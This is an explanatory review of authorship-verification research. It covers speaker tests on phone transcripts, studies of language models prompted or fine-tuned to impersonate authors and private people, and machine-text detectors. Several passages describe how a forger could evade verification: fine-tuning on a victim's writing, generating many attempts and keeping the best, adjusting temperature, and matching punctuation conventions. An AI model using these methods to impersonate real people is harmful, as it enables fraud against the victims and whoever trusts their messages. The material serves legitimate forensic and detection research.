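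Two separate conversations about summer plans might cover different things, such as a student's job and a family holiday, but the two sides of one call follow the same subject from minute to minute. The speakers may also adapt their styles to each other. Aggazzotti and colleagues measured the overlap in subject by counting shared nouns. Same-speaker pairs shared about 11% of their nouns in every set, while different-speaker pairs shared 8.9% in the base set, 12.0% in the hard set and 20.3% in the harder set.

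They first ran programs designed for written text, without any training on the calls. These are the AUCs on the transcripts without capital letters or sentence punctuation:

| Program | Base | Hard | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted word overlap | 0.759 | 0.680 | 0.519 |
| Four-character sequences | 0.805 | 0.710 | 0.572 |
| LUAR (neural, trained on Reddit authors) | 0.803 | 0.711 | 0.547 |
| SBERT (neural, compares meaning) | 0.653 | 0.456 | 0.283 |
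| CISR (neural, trained to ignore subject) | 0.680 | 0.664 | 0.646 |

Most of the programs did well until the researchers controlled the topic, and were close to guessing on the hardest pairs. Other researchers had reported that simple programs could use transcripts to tell speakers apart, but without controlling the topic as strictly. CISR held up best, though it started from a lower score.

SBERT's AUC of 0.283 on the harder set means that it usually rated two strangers in one call as more alike than one person in two calls, because the strangers were talking about the same thing. Reversing its answers would give an AUC of about 0.72. Similar subject matter in this set is therefore good evidence that the speakers are different people, and a program trained on examples can learn to use it.

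When Aggazzotti and colleagues trained a small extra network on pairs from other Fisher speakers, SBERT's AUC on the harder pairs rose from 0.283 to 0.935. They suspected that the program had learned to treat shared nouns as a sign of two speakers. The same trained program scored 0.530 on the base pairs, where that rule is useless. LUAR lost less accuracy when trained on the harder pairs and tested on the base pairs, scoring 0.694 compared with 0.844 when trained on base pairs.

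### StyloSpeaker and its best score

Aggazzotti and Smith built StyloSpeaker, a program that uses features a linguist can interpret, and tested it on the same pairs. It measures the rates of 390 function words and 69 function phrases, contractions such as "that'll", word and sentence lengths, vocabulary, and thousands of short sequences of characters, words and parts of speech. For each pair of transcripts, it takes the size of the difference in each feature, multiplies it by a weight learned from other speakers' transcripts, and converts the sum to a probability that one person produced both.

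StyloSpeaker's AUC was between 0.826 and 0.893 across both transcriptions and all three sets. The relevant comparison is with programs that also trained on Fisher pairs, and the table gives their AUCs on the transcripts with capitals and punctuation. LFTK is a set of readable measurements that does not include the sequences.

| Trained program | Base | Hard | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyloSpeaker | 0.858 | 0.826 | 0.893 |
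| LFTK | 0.665 | 0.679 | 0.833 |
| Four-character sequences | 0.755 | 0.633 | 0.419 |
| SBERT | 0.689 | 0.809 | 0.936 |
| CISR | 0.663 | 0.619 | 0.864 |
| LUAR | 0.764 | 0.801 | 0.909 |

StyloSpeaker did best on the base and hard pairs here, but three neural programs matched it closely or beat it on the harder pairs. Its lead is not secure, because Aggazzotti and colleagues had already reported 0.872 for trained LUAR on the hard pairs of the plainer transcripts, where StyloSpeaker scored 0.829. A version of LUAR first trained on Fisher transcripts, rather than on Reddit alone, scored above 0.9 on all three sets.

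Oddly, StyloSpeaker, like nearly every other trained program in the table, scored highest on the set that should have been the most difficult. Aggazzotti and Smith looked for the reason in the program's weights. On the base pairs, the features with the most weight were mainly typical of conversation, such as "um", "er", "like", "you know" and laughter. As one would expect, a large difference in one of these counted as evidence for two speakers. On the harder pairs, more than half of the leading features were content words such as "family", "computer" and "play". For nearly all of these, including "computer", a large difference counted as evidence that one person had produced both transcripts.

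SBERT seems to have learned that similar transcripts come from different speakers. Someone who discusses computers in one call and holidays in another will have very different counts for "computer", while two strangers discussing computers in one call will both have high counts. StyloSpeaker therefore gets much of its highest score from the way the researchers made the pairs. The four-character program can only treat similarity as a sign of one speaker, so it could not learn the opposite and scored below chance. The two people on a call probably also had the same transcriber, and a closing bracket from the transcriber's notes on laughter and noises was among StyloSpeaker's leading features in this set.

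Outside the experiment, if a blackmailer telephoned twice about the same money, the rule would treat the shared vocabulary as evidence that two different people had called. The hard set is a better guide to how much style matters, because same-speaker and different-speaker pairs share almost the same proportion of nouns, 11.2% and 12.0%. StyloSpeaker scored about 0.83 there, its lowest result. Even that may overstate the role of style, because "friends", "news" and "family" were among the leading features, and sharing them also counted as evidence of different speakers.

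StyloSpeaker reached an AUC of 0.893 on the harder pairs, but with the same settings its yes-or-no answers were right only 50.5% of the time. Always answering "same speaker" would have been right 63% of the time. The program ranked the pairs well, but the standard cut-off was in the wrong place. Aggazzotti and Smith also report an equal error rate of 49% for these settings, which cannot be right if the AUC is 0.893, because the equal error rate could then be at most 33%. They probably calculated it from the answers at that single cut-off.

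A variant that also multiplies the two transcripts' values for each feature made better decisions. On transcripts with punctuation, it was right on 75% of the "harder" pairs, 70% of the "base" pairs and 64% of the "hard" pairs, where subject matter gives least help.

### A ten-minute call is a long sample

Aggazzotti and colleagues also varied the amount of speech. Every program they tried improved as the sample grew from 25 utterances per speaker (about 350 words) to 75 (roughly 1,000 words), and improved only slightly beyond that. A thousand words is less than most of Eder's novels needed, but the programs only had to decide whether two samples came from the same speaker, and they had many training pairs.

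A further check, with only about 100 pairs in each set, compared the first 50 utterances of a call with the last 50. CISR, the program trained to ignore subject, did worse on the later part in all three sets, which would fit the idea that people drift towards each other's style as they talk. SBERT and the four-character program did better on the later part, so this drift is at most part of the explanation.

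These conditions were close to ideal. People made the transcripts and others corrected them, and automatic transcription would be less accurate. The callers were strangers chatting for a study, with no reason to hide who they were. Aggazzotti and colleagues say that neural programs of this kind would not meet the *Daubert* standard in an American court because nobody can explain how they reach a particular decision. They also say that nobody knows how common any given way of speaking is in the population.

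Some of the calls people most want to check are short. In what Aggazzotti and Smith call the grandparent scam, a caller pretends to be a grandchild who urgently needs money. Thirty seconds of such a call might contain 80 words. A word that makes up 1% of a caller's speech would be missing from about 45% of samples that short.

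## Prompted imitations by language models, tested against the people they imitate

Morton thought human imitators fail because they overlook common words. If he was right, a language model ought to do better than Besant, or than a volunteer with a few pages of *The Road*. It produces text by predicting each word from the words before it, so the rate of "the" or "with" is as much a part of the pattern as a favorite phrase.

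In prompted imitation, someone shows a model samples of a person's writing and tells it to write like that person. This takes a minute and requires no knowledge of stylometry, so an ordinary fraudster would probably try it first.

### Authors in the training data

Researchers first tested imitations of famous authors. In *Beyond the surface*, Mikros (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 45 short stories on themes shared by *The Old Man and the Sea* and *Frankenstein*. Nine were in the model's own style. For 18, the prompt only named Ernest Hemingway or Mary Shelley, and for the other 18 it included a 15,000-word excerpt from one of the novels. Mikros compared the stories with the novels using the 1,000 most common words and the cosine distance, the measure used in Cosine Delta. The excerpts brought the imitations somewhat closer to the originals, but the imitations still overlapped a good deal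 with the model's ordinary prose.

GPT-4o's imitations of Hemingway averaged about 13 words per sentence, close to the novel's 14. Mikros counted an average of 41.5 words per sentence in *Frankenstein*, but the imitations of Shelley averaged fewer than 20. GPT-4o matched Hemingway's vocabulary less closely than his sentence length. Hemingway repeats words often and uses about 346 different ones in every 1,000, while the imitations used 478, or 427 when the prompt included the excerpt.

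*ChatGPT struggles to imitate famous authors*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a much larger test by Gabi Kirilloff, Claudia Carroll and their students. They asked ChatGPT for original pieces in the style of ten canonical nineteenth-century authors, including Austen, Dickens and Mark Twain. They then trained a program to tell these pieces from the authors' own writing, using 207 features such as sentence length and word frequency. The best version was right 99% of the time on more than 40,000 pieces of writing.

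Part of that accuracy may come from differences in date rather than authorship. A single modern phrase could identify ChatGPT's imitation of Austen, just as changes in English may partly explain the difference between Austen and Woolf. Kirilloff said the team was not sure why the accuracy was so high.

The imitations of Twain were far more likely than the others to pass as authentic. Kirilloff and Carroll suspect this is because Twain wrote most of the online text connected with him. Austen and Dickens have inspired so many reviews, adaptations and pieces of fan fiction that a model's version of their style may draw heavily on other people's writing.

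A private person's emails are probably not in a language model's training data, and nobody has written fan fiction about her, so the model has only the samples in the prompt to imitate. With a famous author, a close match may also come from passages the model has memorised. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, give this as one reason to distrust results on famous authors. The other is that criminals are more likely to impersonate private people in everyday messages.

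### Four kinds of everyday writing

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested imitations of 400 people who were not famous. They used emails by 150 employees of Enron, an energy company whose messages became public during the investigation into its collapse. The other writers were 100 bloggers, 100 users of the forum site Reddit and 50 journalists. (Zhengxiang Wang is not the Wang who repeated the McCarthy experiment.)

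A model summarized each of about 40,000 genuine texts. A second model then received the summary and five other texts by the same person, picked at random, and wrote a new text with that content in that person's style. Six models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek wrote these imitations. As a check, four of them also wrote texts from the summary alone.

Wang and colleagues trained two kinds of program on the writers' genuine texts to judge the results. A verification program decided whether the imitation and the original text were by the same person. An attribution program ranked all the writers in the set. On genuine texts, the verification program was right between 88% and 91% of the time, and the attribution program put the true author in its top five between 80% and 96% of the time. These are the results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash:

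| Kind of writing | Accepted as the person's: five samples | Accepted: no samples | Person in top five: five samples | Person in top five: no samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 97% | 94% | 92% | 88% |
| Email | 96% | 86% | 60% | 29% |
| Forums | 66% | 53% | 36% | 19% |
| Blogs | 21% | 10% | 44% | 20% |

With five samples, the model seems to have imitated journalists and office workers almost perfectly but bloggers badly. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can partly imitate people's structured, formal writing but struggle with informal writing.

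The success with news looks much less impressive next to the results without samples. Even when the model was given none of the journalist's writing, the verification program accepted 94% of the articles as the journalist's own. It compared each imitation with the article that the summary came from, so the two always shared a subject. Journalists also tend to cover different subjects, which would explain how the attribution program put the right one in its top five 88% of the time. The samples added only three or four points, so the news results mostly reflect content.

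The samples made more difference elsewhere. They doubled the share of emails for which the program ranked the right employee in its top five out of 150, and the gains on forums and blogs were almost as large or larger. So the models did pick up something personal, though part of it may have been colleagues' names or a recurring complaint, which the program could use as easily as style to identify the writer.

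Wang and colleagues tried between two and ten samples, and the scores hardly changed. When they used samples on the same subject as the text to be written, the share with the right person in the top five fell from 69% to 36% on a subset of the emails. They suggest that samples from a narrow range of subjects show less of how someone writes.

The verification program accepted 95% of GPT-4o's news imitations as the journalist's, but GPTZero, a machine-text detector, classified fewer than one in a thousand of them as human.

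### Six verification methods against GPT-4o

Zeng and Nini controlled the content more strictly. They gave GPT-4o a text by one person and samples by another, the target, and told it to rewrite the text in the target's style, rather than asking for a new text from a summary. The targets came from three collections, covering 76 Enron employees, 46 people who had donated text messages and online chats, and 60 British Twitter users, 30 of whom were used for testing. Within each collection, every imitation started from the same text, so only the target varied.

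They prompted the model in four ways:

- The naive prompt was a single sentence that asked for the text to read as though the author of the samples had written it.
- For self-prompting, GPT-4o first wrote its own detailed instructions for imitating the target and then followed them.
- A role-playing prompt cast the model as a specialist in mimicry and gave it a list of features to watch, including punctuation, modal verbs, rare words and misspellings.
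- In a method called Tree of Thoughts, the model drew up three plans and voted on them, wrote five drafts from the winning plan and voted again.

Zeng and Nini then tested the results with six verification methods. Three used texts prepared as for LambdaG, with most of the content words removed: LambdaG, a version of the impostors method, and n-gram tracing, which looks for short sequences of characters that two texts share. The other three, the neural programs AdHominem, LUAR and STAR, used the full text. Zeng and Nini converted every score to the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so a positive number supports the target as author, a negative number counts against the target, and zero is no evidence either way.

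The great majority of the scores were negative. STAR gave strong evidence against the target in all three collections. AdHominem's scores were close to zero, so they were inconclusive rather than a sign that the imitations had succeeded. The evidence was weakest for emails and strongest for tweets, which fits the ranking of formal and informal writing in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. None of the four prompts consistently beat the others, and planning and voting gave no improvement over the single-sentence prompt.

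Zeng and Nini also compared how often each method rejected the imitations with how often it rejected genuine texts by other people. LUAR and STAR rejected the imitations more often in all three collections, even though only the imitations were meant to sound like the target. On emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations than for other people's texts, and n-gram tracing's was 40% higher.

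Those increases are relative, and a rejection rate cannot exceed 100%, so LUAR originally rejected at most 59% of strangers' emails (100/1.69), and n-gram tracing at most 71%. LUAR therefore accepted at least two in five emails by the wrong person even when nobody was attempting an imitation. It is encouraging that LUAR caught more of the imitations, but a bank could not use a program that accepts so many strangers' emails.

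LambdaG and the impostors method rejected a slightly smaller share of the imitations than of strangers' texts in every collection. LambdaG relies mainly on function words, so its result is the closest the experiment comes to testing Morton's claim. GPT-4o may have picked up a little of each target's grammar, or its own grammar may be so ordinary that it is never very far from anyone's.

Every imitation in a collection was a rewrite of the same text, so anything unusual about that text could affect all of them. If the email that Zeng and Nini chose was by someone with strange writing habits, and some of those habits survived the rewriting, they would be part of the reason the methods rejected every imitation. Scoring the original text against each target would show how much the rewriting had changed the score.

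### Too many different words

Zeng and Nini tried to explain why some methods rejected imitations more easily than other people's writing. They cut the texts to the same length, measured the variety of the vocabulary in three ways, and found that GPT-4o's was too varied.

The first was the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Mikros used a version of it on Hemingway. The second was the size of the text after a compression program had shortened it. Such programs replace repeated passages with short references to the earlier occurrence, so a repetitive text shrinks more than a varied one. The third was entropy, which measures how unpredictable the words are:

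H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of the text that one word makes up. If a writer used only four words, equally often, the entropy would be 2 bits. If one of the four made up half the text and the other three a sixth each, it would fall to about 1.8, because a reader could more often guess the next word.

The imitations were more varied than the target's own writing on all three measures in all three collections. GPT-4o reused phrases less often than the people it imitated.

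N-gram tracing collects every different sequence of nine characters in the questioned text and in the known writings, then divides the number they share by the size of the smaller collection. If the questioned text has the smaller collection, with 1,000 sequences, and 300 of them also occur in the known writings, the score is 0.3. Someone who often writes "if you could" repeats the same few sequences in email after email. Text that rarely repeats itself has fewer chances to match them.

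A forger may find it easy to change how repetitive an imitation is. Zeng and Nini left GPT-4o's settings at their defaults, including the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less probable word. Lowering the temperature would make the text more repetitive, though not necessarily in the way that the target author repeats herself.

### Borrowed sentences

Language models did poorly in early attempts to imitate product reviews, as they did with emails. Thompson and Ishihara (2025), in *Unveiling Identity Deception in Cybercrime*, tested whether two versions of ChatGPT could imitate 50 Amazon reviewers. According to Zeng and Nini, ChatGPT failed to copy individual styles and used its own exaggerated vocabulary instead.

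Ishihara then repeated the exercise with newer models. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six that were available in December 2025 and January 2026. From 3,227 Amazon reviewers, they picked the 100 whose reviews were most alike in style. They took six reviews of about 700 words from each and split them into two groups of three. Each model received one group at a time and wrote a new review of a kind of product not covered in that group. One prompt was simple, and the other was more detailed and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases. With two groups, two prompts, 100 reviewers and six models, this produced 2,400 imitations.

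Gupta and Ishihara scored the imitations with LUAR, which turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and was trained to give texts by the same person similar lists. The cosine distance between lists averaged 0.197 for two genuine reviews by one person and 0.371 for two reviews by different people. The cut-off that best separated the two kinds of pair was 0.265, so an imitation passed if it was closer than that to the reviews it was based on.

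| Model | Passed: simple prompt | Passed: detailed prompt | Average distance | Sentences copied exactly: simple | Sentences copied exactly: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 0.300 | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 0.377 | 11 | 17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0.449 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0.458 | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 0.484 | 34 | 47 |
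| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 0.490 | 38 | 2 |

(The paper gives 0.435 as the average for GPT-5.2 Pro and ranks it above GPT-5.2, but its two prompts average 0.458.)

Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time overall, and nothing else passed more than 2.5%. But Gemini had copied whole sentences from the samples. To find out how much repetition was normal, Gupta and Ishihara compared each reviewer's first three reviews with the other three. They found 58 exact matches across all 100 people, all stock phrases that a person might use about any purchase. Gemini had 743 exact matches with the simple prompt and 690 with the prompt that forbade copying.

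The gap is wider per review than in those totals, because the human comparison checked 300 reviews against 300 others, while each prompt produced only 200 reviews from Gemini. Human reviews contained about 0.2 copied sentences each, and Gemini reviews about 3.7.

Gemini also reused sentences with a few words changed. A reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini replaced "fitbit" with "the developers". To score near-copies like this, Gupta and Ishihara divided the number of three-word sequences that two sentences share by the number of different sequences in both. These two sentences share five of ten different sequences, so they score 0.5. Gupta and Ishihara then averaged the highest score for each reviewer. The average was above 0.9 for Gemini and 0.33 for the human reviewers. The other five models scored between 0.09 and 0.29, so they repeated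 the reviewers' phrases less than the reviewers themselves did.

Gupta and Ishihara do not count Gemini's result as real imitation of style, and they think Claude Opus comes closer. This is a fair judgement of the models' abilities, but a forger only needs a letter to pass. The 100 reviewers were chosen on the condition that their genuine reviews all fell within the cut-off of one another, so those reviews always pass. A pass is therefore only about 3 times as likely for the reviewer's own writing as for Gemini 3 Pro's imitation (100/32.5), and 40 times as likely as for Claude Opus 4.5's.

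Copying leaves a different kind of evidence. Coulthard's work on Molloy's confession relied on the fact that people rarely repeat themselves word for word, and the same reasoning applies here. If four sentences of a disputed letter also appear in the person's old letters, someone probably had access to those letters. A tester can check this only with a copy of whatever the forger used.

The more alike a reviewer's six reviews were, the closer the imitations came, with a rank correlation of 0.66 for Gemini, 0.51 for Claude and between 0.38 and 0.45 for the two GPT models and Grok. Whether the reviewer's style was unusual made no reliable difference. Part of the correlation may be arithmetic, since any text will be further on average from three scattered reviews than from three similar ones. Consistent writers are also easier to protect from imitation. These 100 people's reviews were only 0.131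 apart on average, so a tester could set a cut-off for them well below 0.265 without rejecting many genuine reviews.

### Rejecting a machine or rejecting a stranger

Four of the six models produced reviews that were further from the target (0.45 to 0.49) than a random stranger's review would be (0.371). GPT-5.2 was one of the four, even though it had been given three of the target's reviews to imitate.

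The pass rates support the same conclusion. If the distances between strangers' reviews follow a bell curve with the same spread as those between one person's, roughly 7% of strangers would pass the cut-off by chance. Only Gemini passed more often than that. If a model's imitations are less like the target's reviews than a stranger's ordinary reviews are, the model must be doing something that almost no human reviewer does.

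A verification test may reject an imitation because it reads like machine writing, rather than because it differs from the person's writing. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, which makes the first a confound. Zeng and Nini suspect that LUAR and STAR partly detect AI text, although nobody intended them to. That would explain why both programs rejected imitations more often than other people's writing.

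Word counts detect the same machine style. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026), a study of imitations of Walt Whitman, William Wordsworth, Donald Trump and Barack Obama, cites work by O'Sullivan that applied Burrows's Delta to creative writing. In that work, the models' texts formed tight groups, separate from the more varied human texts. Gupta and Ishihara also trained a program to sort reviews into seven classes, one for human reviewers and one for each model. Using counts of words and word pairs, the program was right 86.7% of the time, as often as when it used LUAR's embeddings, and it recognised more than 95% of the human reviews.

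Some of that accuracy may have little to do with style. The 20 most useful words included contractions such as "I've", "it's" and "don't", and six of these appear in the list twice. A program that counts words would not list the same word twice, so the two versions must differ in some way that print does not show. The most likely difference is the apostrophe, which can be straight or curly. If so, the program was partly sorting reviews by a typing convention, which a forger could match with a search and replace. The same convention may also have increased the measured distance between some models' reviews and the target, since LUAR works on the unaltered text.

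The confound doesn't matter to a bank if a customer writes all her own letters, because the bank can correctly reject a forgery for reading like a chatbot. But some customers use chatbots themselves, and the bank might reject their real letters for the same reason. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that when newer models rewrote people's personal narratives, the largest changes were in function words and vocabulary, which authorship tests depend on. Claude and especially Gemini pulled the texts towards a common profile, both on character sequences and on Burrows's Delta. GPT-5.4 left more of the original writer's style recoverable.

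Suppose a test rejects 97.5% of machine imitations and 5% of the letters that a customer writes unaided. It is then 19.5 times as likely to reject an imitation as a genuine letter. If she has a chatbot polish half of her letters, and the test rejects 60% of the polished ones, it rejects 32.5% of her genuine letters overall and is only 3 times as likely to reject an imitation.

Asking which human writer an imitation most resembles avoids the confound, because a machine style counts against every human candidate about equally. The attribution results of Wang and colleagues come close to this test, and the samples roughly doubled the model's success on emails, forums and blogs. The models evidently do write more like the person, while remaining recognisable as models. This matters for police work, where the question is often which of two or three people wrote a message, because an imitation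 that any verification program would reject could still point to the wrong suspect.

### Old models, single attempts and long samples

These results may not hold for later models. GPT-4o was nearly two years old when Zeng and Nini published, and developers have since replaced the models that Gupta and Ishihara tested. Newer models are not necessarily better at imitation, as the reviews by GPT-5.2 suggest, but they may overuse different phrases or show more or less variety. Gupta and Ishihara say that researchers should repeat such tests regularly.

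The forgers in these experiments also asked only once and submitted whatever came back. Someone with a copy of the verification program could ask for 50 versions and submit the one that scored best. If each version had a 2.5% chance of passing, the rate for Claude, and the chances were independent, at least one of the 50 would pass 72% of the time (1 − 0.975⁵⁰). The chances would not be fully independent, because some people are harder to imitate than others and all 50 attempts might fail for them. Even so, the pass rate for single attempts is a poor guide to how often a forger who keeps trying would succeed. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks with open-source models got past verification programs up to 78% of the time.

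The texts were also long. The reviews ran to about 700 words, and Zeng and Nini joined tweets into samples of 500 words and punctuation marks, with another 2,000 by the target for comparison. A message asking an employee to change a supplier's bank details might have 40 words, which would contain less evidence of either the machine's style or the target's.

Most of the measures were not word-frequency tests in Burrows's sense. Mikros used one, but on two famous novelists. Gupta and Ishihara's distances come from a neural program whose workings nobody can interpret. For private people, the best evidence about function words still comes from LambdaG, which rejected most of GPT-4o's imitations, though they were slightly harder to reject than strangers' texts.

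None of the three studies of private people asked human readers to judge the texts. Zeng and Nini, and Gupta and Ishihara, warn that an imitation that fails every program's test may still convince a colleague or a relative, who will usually read it once and quickly.

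## Models trained on one writer, and programs that identify machines and people

Researchers have asked human readers to judge fine-tuned imitations, which are texts from a language model further trained on one person's writing. Prompting leaves the model unchanged, whereas fine-tuning adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that at each point in the person's writing the model gives a higher probability to the word the person used. Many of these adjustments concern common words, because such words make up so much of ordinary prose. Fine-tuning might therefore capture habits that prompted imitations mostly missed.

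### Daniel Dennett and his model

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, a leading philosopher of mind. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), they asked Dennett ten philosophical questions. Participants then saw his answer to a question mixed with four from the model and had to pick out his.

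*On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) reports that experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time and readers of philosophy blogs 48%, compared with 20% for guessing. Both scores were lower than the researchers had expected. Ordinary participants did not do significantly better than guessing.

An expert's choice is still some evidence. The odds that a given answer is Dennett's are 1 to 4 before anyone reads the answers and 51 to 49 after an expert picks it, so the choice has a likelihood ratio of about 4. But the experts knew that exactly one of the five answers was genuine and could compare them side by side. Someone who receives a single message has neither advantage. The experts may also have relied more on Dennett's opinions than on his style, since they would notice an argument he had spent his career opposing.

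### Thirty authors, before and after training

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared prompting with fine-tuning. They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing and paid them to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the new passage's content.

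For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o. They bought each author's complete works as e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. The copy then learned to turn each description back into the author's passage. The researchers left the passages that the human writers had to imitate out of the training data.

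Readers saw a human imitation and a machine imitation without knowing which was which, and chose the better one. When judging style, they also saw the author's original passage. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college graduates recruited online.

| Readers | Question | Chose the prompted model | Chose the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
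| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| College graduates | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| College graduates | Better written | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues emphasise odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than these percentages do. Their ratio for the trained writers' judgements of style after fine-tuning is 8.16, which sounds like eight choices to one. But it divides the odds of choosing a machine passage by the odds of choosing a human one, and in a two-way choice that is the square of the simple odds. Choosing the machine 74% of the time gives odds of about 2.85 to 1, and the square of 2.85 is 8.1. (The percentages for prompting come from running the same calculation backwards.)

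Fine-tuning still changed the result substantially, and it also got nearly all the passages past the machine-text detectors. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Its rival GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. The 3% is probably a single passage, because the 30 models wrote only one each. With so few passages, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, which is still far below 97%.

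The fine-tuned models were judged against human imitators, not the authors themselves. The imitators had 20 sample passages to work from, while each model had trained on the author's complete works. A reader might think a model imitated Han Kang better than a graduate student did and still be able to tell both imitations from her own writing. The models for Han Kang, Haruki Murakami and two other authors trained on English translations, so any habits with function words that they picked up were largely the translators'.

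The researchers also did not run a word-frequency test on the passages. Of the style measures, the density of clichés best explained the detectors' results before fine-tuning, but it no longer explained them afterwards. This suggests the models lost the usual machine style, but it doesn't show how closely their rates of "the" and "with" matched the author's.

Training a model on an author's work and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. Having more of an author's text to train on did not produce better imitations. But every author in the experiment had published books, so the results do not show whether a forger could succeed with far less text, such as 200 stolen emails.

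### The trained model as a test

Researchers can also use a model trained on one author to test authorship. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Harrison Stropkay and colleagues trained small models from scratch, each on 643,041 tokens (words or pieces of words) by one of eight authors, including Austen, Dickens, Twain and the Oz writers Baum and Thompson. They held back one book by each author, then measured how well every model predicted it.

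Their measure is cross-entropy loss. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to the token that comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and the next a probability of 0.1, the losses are 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.5. A lower loss means a better prediction. Training stopped when a model's loss on its own author's text fell to 3.0, which is equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of about one in twenty.

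In all ten repetitions, which used different samples of text, the held-back book had the lowest loss under its own author's model. The test also assigned the fifteenth Oz book to Thompson, as most scholars do, although the publisher had put Baum's name on it. It correctly attributed a non-Oz book by each writer too, so it was not relying only on the setting.

Some of this success probably came from subject matter. When the researchers kept only the content words, the models reliably recognised six of the eight authors, and five when they kept only the function words. With only the parts of speech, such as "noun" or "verb", they recognised three. Models trained on complete text did better than all of these.

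Like Delta, this test always selects an author, and a tester cannot read the loss as odds. If one model's loss is 0.01 per token lower than the other's, the nominal odds over 1,024 tokens are about 28,000 to 1 in favour of that model's author. Such figures need calibration, as LambdaG's raw scores did, because neither model describes its author perfectly.

A forgery written by a fine-tuned model would be especially difficult for this test, because the forger's model chooses words that are probable given the victim's past writing, and the test accepts texts whose words are probable by the same measure. If the forger's model and the test's model had trained on the same letters, the forgery could easily score as well as a genuine letter. Stropkay and colleagues acknowledge that imitators might fool their method more easily than traditional methods based on subtler habits. Deliberate attacks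 have already fooled some verification systems.

### What a machine-text detector decides

A machine-text detector scores a text without needing any of the named person's writing. A higher threshold for labeling a text machine-written means fewer false accusations against human writers but more missed machine texts.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and an open-source detector based on the RoBERTa model. They used 1,992 passages of news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of reviews, and matched human writing with text from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On medium and long passages, Pangram almost never mistook human text for machine text or the reverse. The other two commercial detectors did fairly well, but the open-source one was not reliable enough for serious use.

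The detectors differed more on passages of fewer than 50 words. Pangram remained largely accurate, while Jabarian and Imas judged GPTZero and OriginalityAI unsuitable at that length. Pangram also still detected text that had been run through StealthGPT, a tool for disguising machine writing.

A detector can judge a passage of 50 words, while Delta works poorly on 2,000, probably because detection is a much easier task. A detector is trained to find habits that a few widely used models share, and its developers can generate as many training examples as they like. A test of whether a particular director wrote a 40-word email can rely only on the director's own writing.

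Jabarian and Imas suggest that an organisation first decide how many false accusations it can tolerate, then set each detector's threshold to stay within that limit and compare how much machine text each one catches. With a limit of 0.5%, a company checking 10,000 human-written letters would wrongly flag up to 50. Pangram was the only detector that met this limit without missing much machine text.

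People can also learn to identify machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had people label 300 articles as human-written or machine-written. The majority vote of five frequent chatbot users was wrong about only one article, even though some of the machine text had been paraphrased to avoid detection.

General-purpose models have caught up with the specialised programs. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a document and a plain prompt asking whether a human or an AI had written it. Across more than 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written ones, the same as the latest version of Pangram. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English, and Pangram flagged none. If Pangram is equally likely to make errors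 on other texts of the same kind, it almost certainly flags fewer than 0.03% of human ones wrongly.

These results are excellent, but the detectors were mostly tested on text from models writing in their ordinary style. Passages from fine-tuned models got past Pangram in 2025, so a verdict of "human" doesn't rule out a forger who has trained a model. Pangram has released new versions since then.

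### Druckenmiller's article

Correctly identifying a text as machine-written can also mislead people. On 24 August 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an opinion article in which the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for intervening in the bond market. The article got extra attention because the two men had worked together under George Soros. People soon posted on social media that Pangram had identified it as machine-written.

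Pangram correctly identified the use of AI in Stanley Druckenmiller's *Wall Street Journal* op-ed. When a reporter asked, Druckenmiller answered "of course I used AI" and compared it to using a calculator for maths (Stein, 2026, *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*). The Journal's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, said that "nobody can doubt that his op-ed is his genuine opinion" and pointed to the paper's long relationship with Druckenmiller.

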